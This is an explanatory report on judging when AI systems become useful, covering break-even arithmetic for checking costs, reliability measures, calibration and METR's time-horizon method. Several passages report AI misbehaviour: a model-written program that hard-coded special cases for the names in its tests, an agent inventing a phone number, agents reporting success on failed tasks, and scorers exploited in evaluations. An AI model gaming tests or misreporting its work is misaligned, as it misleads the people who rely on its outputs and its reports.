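# Detecting when AI systems become useful in a scientific field

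## When does an AI system count as useful in a field?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text and computer code. They have become everyday tools in some fields, but in others people are still trying to establish whether they help at all. Many software engineers now rely on them, mostly as agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a file editor, over many steps to complete a task. This change in software happened quickly. Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI work at Tesla, was calling agents useless in October 2025 but was coding mostly in English three months later, according to the news site The Decoder. In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post republished by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

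Laboratory biologists can ask the same models questions and get fluent answers, but it is harder to show that the answers help an experiment succeed. A programmer who runs the code often sees within seconds when it fails, while a biologist may wait days for a result. If the experiment fails, the biologist may not know whether the advice, the materials or poor technique caused the failure.

Whether a system is useful, then, depends on its ability, the verification cost (the time or money needed to find out whether an output is right), and the damage from errors that nobody finds. A system is useful for a task when people are better off using it than doing without it, after accounting for checking and failures. The usefulness threshold is the success rate at which a system becomes useful, and a crossing is the period in which a system's performance on a kind of work passes that threshold.

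### Success rates and elicitation

Most evidence about what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Results are usually reported as a success rate, the share of tasks, or of attempts at one task, that the model gets right. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that these rates can be too high or too low. Tasks specified precisely enough to score automatically can also be trained on, so a high score may overstate how well the model handles a vaguer request. A low score may result from a login puzzle or usage limit that a person could quickly resolve.

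Models with top benchmark scores can still fall short at real work, as the research group Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave results for six current models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for employees.

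A success rate also depends on who runs the test. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, regards elicitation as protection against underestimating them, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions carefully written prompts and access to outside tools. Some gains take little effort. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5 to check its documents thoroughly before submitting them, and experts preferred its work to a human professional's 5 percentage points more often.

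Other gains require more computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when researchers raised the cap on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, from 1 million to 10 million. In one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a cap below 30 million tokens. On a health benchmark, though, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work. That may well be right, but the technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), does not rule out two other explanations for the health result: the models may lack the knowledge, or the automated scoring may have left no room to reward better answers.

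*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, concludes that a claim about what a model can do describes only the configuration tested unless it explains how the testers elicited that performance. Usefulness depends on the success rate that a particular user gets with their own prompts, tools and patience.

### First success, paying use and unsupervised use

People discussing AI progress often conflate three events: a model first succeeds at a task, using it for that task starts to save time or money, and people can leave it to do the task without checking its work. These events can happen far apart in time.

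In one example of a first success, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It did so with one avoidable human intervention, when it had lost track of some stored credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's forms. Kapoor and colleagues value such runs as early warnings, because what works once under favourable conditions may soon be common. They also caution that a single success is only weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

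An AI system must be much more dependable if it is to be used without supervision. It must succeed on nearly every attempt, even when conditions change slightly, and fail in ways the user can foresee. An average success rate doesn't capture all of this, so researchers have devised separate measures of consistency. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can finish, uses as its headline figure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It warns against taking this figure to mean that tasks of that length can be delegated (METR, 2026). Some tasks that are hard to check and where reliability is critical are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

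Rates that high are hard even to measure. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and that far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty. Lijo (2026) gets a similar number from ordinary statistics in *Counting the Bandages*. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than 0.85% of the time on a given kind of task, someone has to check 352 of its outputs on that kind of task and find them all correct.

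### The break-even rule

Between those two events lies the crossing, and simple arithmetic locates it. Suppose a person needs time T to do a task by hand. With an AI system the person spends time a writing the request and time v checking the result, and the system gets the task right with probability p. When the system fails, the person notices and does the task by hand after all. The expected time with the system is a + v + (1 − p)T. Using it pays when that comes to less than T, which rearranges to:

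p > (a + v) / T

If a task takes 60 minutes, writing the request takes 5 and checking the result takes 10, p must exceed 15/60, or 25%. A system that fails almost three times in four is then still worth using. If checking takes 45 minutes, p must exceed 50/60, or 83%. The same model can therefore be useful to one person but waste the time of another who takes longer to check its output. If writing the request and checking the result together take as long as the task, no success rate is high enough.

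Patwardhan and colleagues apply the same rule to real measurements in an appendix. Their tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's output took 109. The models needed only a few minutes, so the threshold success rate is about 27% or 28%. They counted an attempt as a success if a second expert preferred the model's work to a human professional's. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the comparisons. By this rule, an expert using it would work at 0.87 times the speed of one working alone. The later o4-mini won 29.1%, just above the threshold, for a speed of 1.02. GPT-5 won 39% and reached 1.12. Dividing the expert's time by the model's, without counting review or failures, would have made GPT-5 look 90 times faster than the expert.

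These savings are calculated, and nobody timed experts doing the work both ways. The definition of success is also strict, because an output can be good enough and still lose to a professional's. Lijo therefore treats the time needed to fix a failed draft as unknown, anywhere from nothing to a full redo, and estimates that GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of 1.12 to 3.56. The upper end doesn't depend on the quality of the outputs, because it assumes that fixing failed drafts takes no time. As long as an expert reviews every output for 109 minutes, even a flawless model would speed up this work by less than a factor of four.

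Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania popularised the same reasoning as the "Equation of Agentic Work". *Management as AI superpower*, an early 2026 essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, estimates that AI saves three hours on a seven-hour task, given a 72% success rate and an hour of checking. The rule gives about four hours before subtracting time for writing the request, so the essay's estimate seems to allow about an hour for that. Unlike the 39% for GPT-5, the 72% counts ties with the human expert as successes.

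### Errors that slip past the check

People do not catch every AI failure. In a trial, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem picked because GPT-4 would handle it badly. According to Lijo, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The GPT-4 group saved 11.5 minutes each but produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Lijo calculates that this was worthwhile only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

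To put this into the rule, let m be the share of failures that the check misses, and let each missed failure cost L. A failure now costs (1 − m)T + mL on average, since the person redoes the ones that the check catches and pays L for the others. A success saves T − a − v. Using the system pays when:

(1 − p)[(1 − m)T + mL] < T − a − v

For the same 60-minute task with 10 minutes of checking, if the check misses one failure in five and each missed failure adds 600 minutes, the average failure adds 168 minutes. A success saves 45 minutes, so p must exceed about 73%. If the check misses half the failures and each missed failure adds 2,400 minutes (a working week), the average failure adds 1,230 minutes and p must exceed about 96%.

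| Checking time v (minutes) | Share of failures missed m | Cost of a missed failure L (minutes) | Success rate needed | Minutes gained per task from one more percentage point of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none missed | 25% | 0.6 |
| 45 | 0 | none missed | 83% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 600 | 73% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2,400 | 96% | 12.3 |

The same arithmetic shows when checking is no longer worth the time. Without a check, every failure leads to the loss L. In the 600-minute case, dropping the check saves 10 minutes but adds 432 minutes to the average failure, so it makes sense only above a success rate of about 97.7%. A sensible person would therefore work by hand below 73%, use the system and check its work between 73% and nearly 98%, and stop checking only above that. In the 2,400-minute case, the threshold for dropping the check is above 99%.

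Holding v fixed is a simplification, because people can choose how long to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R, and letting it through loses c, then checking saves time only while the system's error rate q is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is the 0.85% used to calculate the 352 checks. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of q divided by the threshold, so each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens checking by about 11.5 minutes. As long as q stays above the threshold, errors get through at the threshold rate, because people check less as the model improves. A better model therefore makes the work faster, but makes it more accurate only after checking has stopped.

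### Slow feedback and abrupt change

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat feedback delay as central to verification cost. In their model, the cost of checking an output equals the checker's wage times the time the world takes to reveal whether the output was right, divided by the checker's experience. The delay runs from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture investment. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts also charge more, and their wages may rise faster than their speed. The formula is a modelling choice and isn't based on measurements. It fits the order of adoption they point to, in which the first widely used systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds.

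Slow feedback raises three quantities in the break-even rule. Checking takes longer because careful reading has to replace a quick test. Reading also misses more errors than a test would, so m rises. L grows with each day that people build on an undetected mistake. A bad line of code that crashes immediately wastes a minute, whereas a bad choice in an experiment may use up the samples and two weeks of somebody's time before anyone suspects it. This is much of the reason a model of the same general ability can be past the threshold in software but short of it in a wet lab, where people run physical experiments on biological or chemical samples.

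When errors waste more time, small gains in success rate also have a larger effect on whether people use a system, as the last column of the table shows. In the 2,400-minute case, a system with a 95% success rate loses its user about 16 minutes per task, while one with a 98% success rate saves about 20. A three-point gain that looks small near the top of a benchmark chart can therefore move a careful person from refusing the system to using it every day.

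Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that such jumps do not depend on the particular numbers. In their model, a worker chooses how often to delegate a task to the AI and how much effort to put into checking. For any given checking effort, the worker's expected benefit changes linearly with how often the worker delegates, so the best choice is either never or always. When a slight improvement changes the slope from negative to positive, the best choice jumps from never to always. The jumps are between working by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them.

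Lijo found the pattern in an experiment where one language model reviewed drafts by another. The reviewer could look up nine lines in company accounts. Its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and an undetected error wasted 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. It rarely checked only some of the lines. This is weak evidence about people, because the model was following figures in its prompt, but the switch from checking nothing to checking everything happened near the calculated threshold.

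A field should change its habits more gradually than a single user does, because thresholds vary with the length of the task, how easy it is to check, and who is doing it. A field would change within a few months only if many of its tasks had similar thresholds or p rose sharply in that time.

### Bowman's account of usefulness

*Against Vibes*, a March 2026 essay by the programming-language researcher William J. Bowman, reaches a similar conclusion from a sceptic's perspective. It criticises people who declare that a new model is more useful without saying for what or for whom. Bowman argues that usefulness depends on how much effort it takes to encode the task in a prompt compared with doing the work directly, how much effort it takes to verify the output compared with verifying a person's work, and how far the task is about the finished product rather than the process of making it.

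Bowman gives an example at each extreme. In the first, Bowman asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that turned a private notation for grammars into type definitions in the language Haskell. After eight hours of prompting, the code passed the tests in the prompts but was still useless, with visible type errors and special cases for names that occurred in the tests. Bowman could have written a correct program, of 300 or 400 lines, in less time. In terms of the rule, a already exceeded T, so p no longer mattered. In the second, Bowman wanted to install a software package but had forgotten its name. Searching by hand would have been tedious, but a vague one-line request was enough to produce the command, a single line that an experienced user recognises on sight.

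The essay adds two things that the break-even rule leaves out. The rule counts the work of checking the AI's output but not the checking that careful people do of their own work, so v should be only the extra checking that the AI's output needs. Bowman expects the extra to be large, because a model's output is plausible by design and its errors are unlike those people have learned to look for in each other's work. The extra checking may even grow as models improve. Mollick (2026) gives this some support in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observing that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. If so, m can rise as p rises, which cancels part of the gain from a better model.

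The other addition concerns work that people do in order to learn. A student's hundredth version of a textbook program, for example, has no value as a program. Bowman sees much research code the same way, because writing it produces the understanding that the research is for. No value of p makes a system useful for such work, and a measure that counts only finished outputs will miss the learning that people lose when a system does the work for them.

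### Where the assumptions fail

The rule assumes the user knows p. A user who misjudges it checks too much or too little, and checking too little is the worse mistake. When Lijo told the reviewing model that 3% of drafts were wrong, but the true rate was 30%, the model skipped checking entirely in 29 of 40 cases. Wrong figures then reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model was given the true rate. Using the times assumed in the experiment, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

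A worker who sends off a faulty report may also not bear all of L, because some of the consequences can fall on somebody else. In the case with a threshold of 73%, if the worker bears only 60 of the 600 minutes that a missed error costs, the worker's own threshold drops to 25%. Between those two thresholds, using the system is rational for the worker but a loss for the organisation. Huang and colleagues' model, which assumes no bias or carelessness, shows the same pattern. Workers who are poor at spotting errors hand over too much, and the value of their work to the institution falls. Heavy use of a system is therefore weaker evidence of a crossing than it seems.

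Usefulness also depends on how well the user can check the AI's work. Bowman concludes that users will still need expertise in the field, and One Useful Thing credits the success of business students who built software prototypes in four days to what they already knew about their industries. Expertise probably does help with checking, but novices can save more time with AI because they take so long by hand. Suppose a missed error loses the user 2,400 minutes. An expert who needs one hour to do the task by hand and catches four in five of the AI's failures breaks even if the AI succeeds about 91% of the time. A novice who needs ten hours and catches no failures breaks even at about 76%. Trials are needed to find out which of them gains more from AI.

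Two further simplifications make the rule too strict. People often repair a faulty draft instead of starting again. In the example with 45 minutes of checking, replacing a 60-minute redo with a 20-minute repair lowers the threshold from 83% to 50%. The rule also leaves out the mistakes people make when working by hand. If 5% of their results contain a mistake that wastes 600 minutes, the threshold of 73% drops to about 61%.

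Rare but severe mistakes can make an AI system less useful than its time savings suggest. Experts who graded GPT-5's losing outputs in *GDPval* judged roughly 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimate of time saved leaves out the effects of such mistakes. If reviewers missed all of them and each one wasted more than about 47 hours of work, they would cancel out all the time saved.

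### Cheap retries and automatic checks

Whether retrying after a failure helps depends on who checks the output. When a person reviews every attempt, each retry requires another review. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who keeps resampling until an output is acceptable. The expected time is then the model's time plus the review time, divided by the success rate. Compared with a single attempt, resampling raises GPT-5's speed relative to an unaided expert from 1.12 to 1.39 times, and lowers GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46 times. The success rate needed to save time stays the same, and retrying only enlarges the gain or loss from a single attempt.

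Automatic checking changes the threshold. Suppose a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one at negligible cost, and let each attempt cost c in the equivalent of the person's time. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct answer as the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, because a system that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. Using the system then pays when a + c/p is less than T, or:

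p > c / (T − a)

With the 60-minute task, a 5-minute request and attempts worth half a minute each, the threshold success rate falls to 0.9%, so a system that fails 98 times in 100 is useful if a machine discards the failures. Mathematics comes close to this where software can check a proof line by line.

The formula of Erol and colleagues assumes that attempts are independent, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. Pass@k, the standard measure of what retries can achieve, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 60 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. But an average success rate of 5% could also describe a model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. For that model, pass@60 is still 5%, so retries add cost without solving more tasks.

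Where no cheap test exists, a model can check the work, but this adds to the cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having a coding agent's model check its own work at every step multiplied the cost of a run by 3.0 to 3.9, while using a small local model as the checker multiplied it by 2.1 to 2.3. Checking can recover its cost by ending failing runs early, but self-checking at every step would have to shorten runs by 66% to break even, and the largest reduction in the experiments was 19%. Even so, these costs are small compared with the cost of an expert's time. According to the figures in *GDPval*, an attempt by GPT-5 cost under a dollar, and an expert's review of it cost $86.

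An automatic check must also be accurate, because retries give even a slightly wrong check many chances to accept a bad output. Suppose a system succeeds on 5% of attempts and the check accepts 1% of the failures. About one in six accepted outputs will be wrong, because failures are so much more common than successes. A system that keeps trying until it passes will find gaps in a test as readily as it finds solutions. Bowman's Haskell program, for example, passed every test it was given, but it contained special cases for the names in those tests.

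## How can occasional success be told from dependable success?

The break-even rule treats a system's success rate as one number, but two agents with the same rate can be very different to work with. Suppose two agents each score 70% on ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same seven and never solves the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any of the ten each time it tries. After a week with A, a user knows which tasks to give it, but a user of B has to check everything, including the kinds of task B got right the day before.

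Distinguishing these agents takes repeated runs, because both will solve about seven tasks if each task is run only once. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is p^k. Benchmarks average both over their tasks. A third measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. It equals 1 when the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 when every attempt has a 50% chance of success.

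| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |
| Pass^5 | 70% | 17% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

B is the better agent when a machine can check answers with almost no effort, but A is far better for work that nobody checks, provided the user gives it only the seven tasks it can do.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that needs consistent results. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k runs. Testers estimate it from n runs with c successes by calculating the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in ten runs, that is 21 of the 252 possible sets of five, or 8%. Raising the observed success rate, 0.7, to the fifth power gives 17%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu,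 2026) shows that this simpler method gives too high a figure on average, because overestimating the success rate p raises p^k more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these estimates also assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. This is easy to ensure in a simulation, but an agent that has cancelled a real booking or used up a sample can't start again.

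### Repeated attempts in practice

Early agents were much less dependable than their headline scores implied. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). *CORE-Bench* (2024) asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. On its hardest version, an agent built on GPT-4o solved 22% of tasks in a single attempt but only 9% in all three attempts. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs such tests independently, has since declared CORE-Bench solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when it used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

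Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested newer models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran each model 20 times per task and checked whether it had left the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts overall, and on all 20 attempts at 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the 47.5% would have been about 0.03%, so Opus 5 is much more like agent A than agent B. Kimi-K3's overall success rate was 57.4%, only nine points lower, but it succeeded every time on just 17.6% of the tasks, so someone choosing tasks to hand over entirely would find 2.7 times as many for Opus 5.

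The smaller Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B. It averaged 52%, solving 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. Li and colleagues then trained it further on similar tasks, which raised its average to 61%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found almost no difference in the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes. A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k may therefore indicate where a model could next become dependable, although Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k does not predict what training will achieve.

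An agent can also be dependable for one kind of decision and erratic for another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents multi-stage analytical projects and sorted the tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers. Across three attempts, GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks than on the "stop" tasks, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5.

### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest attempt to measure dependability. It identifies four dimensions that recur in how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is reliable.

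| Dimension | What it covers | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Average of three scores, one of which is outcome consistency |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
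| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence c matches the result y (1 for success, 0 for failure) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

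The study first appeared in February 2026, and its final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest models date from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested each model on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions five ways, altered the data formats and made tools fail at random.

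Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated more realistic confidence, but their outcomes were only slightly more consistent. Most models still performed well when tools failed, yet many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

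All 15 models are older than Claude Opus 5, whose results on the business tasks hint that dependability has improved. It kept 71% of its average score when all 20 attempts had to succeed, while GPT-4o kept 41% over only eight attempts. This comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different tasks.

### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency isn't. An agent can score well on it by failing every time. In the GAIA results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both score 0.84 for outcome consistency. An agent with an average success rate of 13% can't score below 0.55, whereas one at 50% can score zero. A model that begins to solve hard tasks occasionally will therefore look less consistent than one that never solves them, even though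 it has improved.

Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B's true outcome consistency is 0.16, but its measured consistency would average about 0.33 with five runs per task, because on some tasks all five runs would succeed or all five would fail by chance.

Equal weighting makes the overall reliability score slow to rise, because a third of it comes from robustness, which is already 0.86 or higher for 14 of the 15 agents on GAIA and has little room to improve. Between the least and most accurate agents, overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.84, while accuracy rises from 13% to 79%. Reliability lags by less than these raw numbers suggest, since its rise covers 48% of the distance from the least accurate agent's score to a perfect one, compared with 76% for accuracy.

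A user could avoid the weighting problem by not averaging the measures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps them separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing starts. This seems better for deciding whether to use a system, since good robustness doesn't help a user whose agent gives different answers on different days. For agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, which the Princeton score leaves out.

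Another objection is that an agent shouldn't lose marks for reaching a right answer by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for creative work and let users drop similarity of steps from the score. On GAIA, dropping it changes no agent's score by more than about 0.02, because it makes up only a ninth of the total. In research, whether an agent should repeat the same steps depends on the task. Two different proofs of a theorem are more reassuring than the same proof twice. But in a routine data analysis, varied steps are a warning sign, because an agent that discards outliers differently from run to run may get matching results by luck.

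The narrow range of tests is a harder objection to answer, because two benchmarks, each with a single set of tools, provide little evidence about laboratory work or mathematics. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could, and they acknowledge that this may make the agents look better than they are. The effect may be small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that coding agents varied about as much from run to run at temperature zero as at normal settings. The accuracy of one agent, DeepSWE-preview, also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero.

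### How many runs it takes

If a system fails with probability q, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. With a 1% failure rate, 300 straight successes would happen only 4.9% of the time. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lijo's figure of 352 error-free outputs comes from the same calculation. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 470.

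Small differences between good systems also take many runs to establish. Suppose a system's true success rate is 90% and a laboratory wants evidence that the rate is above 85%. A one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive needs about 280 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 85% is another system's success rate and must also be estimated from runs, each system needs about 540.

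Few published scores are based on enough runs to reliably detect small differences between models. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, repeating the whole benchmark ten times for each setup. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a new model beats its predecessor by two or three points on one run of a benchmark, the difference may be due to chance.

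In software, 300 runs may require only computing time. When each run is a two-week experiment that uses up samples, hardly anyone could do that many, so direct proof of dependability will tend to come last in the fields with the slowest feedback.

### Why repeating the same tasks isn't enough

These sample sizes assume independent runs, and testers rarely have them. The usual shortcut is to run a few tasks many times. That shows how the agent does on those tasks but reveals little about others. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average score is:

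(variance between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

Repeating the same tasks shrinks only the second term. If the tasks differ in difficulty, the tester can reduce the first term only by adding new tasks.

In one simulated example, 20 tasks with 20 runs each give an average score of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points. The 400 runs carry about as much information as 47 runs on 47 different tasks.

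GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study, with an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If its five runs per task were all independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points either way. Applying the same correction for differences between tasks roughly doubles the margin to 14 points, so the true rate for tasks of this kind could be anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 90s.

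The problem is worst for claims that an agent almost never fails. If an agent succeeds in all 300 runs, but these are 30 runs on each of ten tasks, the result is strong evidence about those ten tasks. It amounts to only ten successes as evidence about the field the tasks came from, and that is compatible with the agent always failing on as many as 26% of the field's tasks.

Some testers state which kind of uncertainty they are reporting. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for one overall score and states that the interval treats the set of tasks as fixed. The interval is narrow because it covers only variation between runs on those tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks. If that share is one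 half, 300 runs split evenly across ten tasks give about as much information as 19 independent runs.

Spreading 300 runs over 300 tasks would give the best estimate of the average, but agents A and B would look identical again. Two runs on each of 150 tasks are enough to tell them apart, because A's two runs on a task always agree, while B's agree only 58% of the time.

### Agents that flag their own failures

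A system can be useful at a lower success rate if it warns the user which outputs are likely to be wrong. The quality of these warnings depends on calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which outputs to check. Agent B can't give more useful warnings than this before it starts work, because its chance of success is 70% on every task.

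The break-even rule shows how much the user gains from discrimination. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task with 45 minutes of checking, the threshold was 83%. If the agent flags 80% of its failures and 10% of its successes, a discrimination of about 0.85, and the user does the flagged tasks by hand without checking the agent's work, the threshold drops to 62%. If the agent instead flags 60% of its failures and 40% of its successes, a discrimination of about 0.6, following the flags raises the threshold to 85%, so the user would do better to ignore them.

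*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 programming tasks. When reviewing finished code written with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated that 73% of it would work, but 35% did. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The estimates were also poor at separating working code from failing code, with discrimination scores between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is random guessing. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made all three less overconfident and raised Claude's discrimination to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks that gain could be chance.

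Overconfidence is the easier fault to repair. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error. Such a correction lowers the confidence numbers but leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help a user tell good outputs from bad ones. Calibration may also improve without the agent getting better at judging its own work, since an agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes well calibrated once it succeeds 90% of the time. This could explain part of the progress Rabanser and colleagues saw. They found that discrimination improved on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 reached 0.72, but not noticeably on GAIA.

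Users may not notice the failures either. Li and colleagues found that in many failed attempts at the business tasks, the agent made valid changes to the records and the attempt ended normally, sometimes with the agent reporting success.

A separate program may give better warnings of failure than the agent itself. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on signals from an agent's whole run, and it beat the methods they compared it with on both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a pooled score can mix real foresight with differences in task difficulty. Recognising hard tasks helps someone decide which finished outputs to check, but stopping a bad run early requires confidence that falls when that particular attempt goes wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found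 that the agents' confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

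## How fast has the length of software tasks AI can finish grown?

AI agents tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR uses this pattern to compare models on a single scale. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, press reports on METR's latest update gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for the best models.

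### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For instance, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

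The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the model's chance of success p follows:

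ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t)

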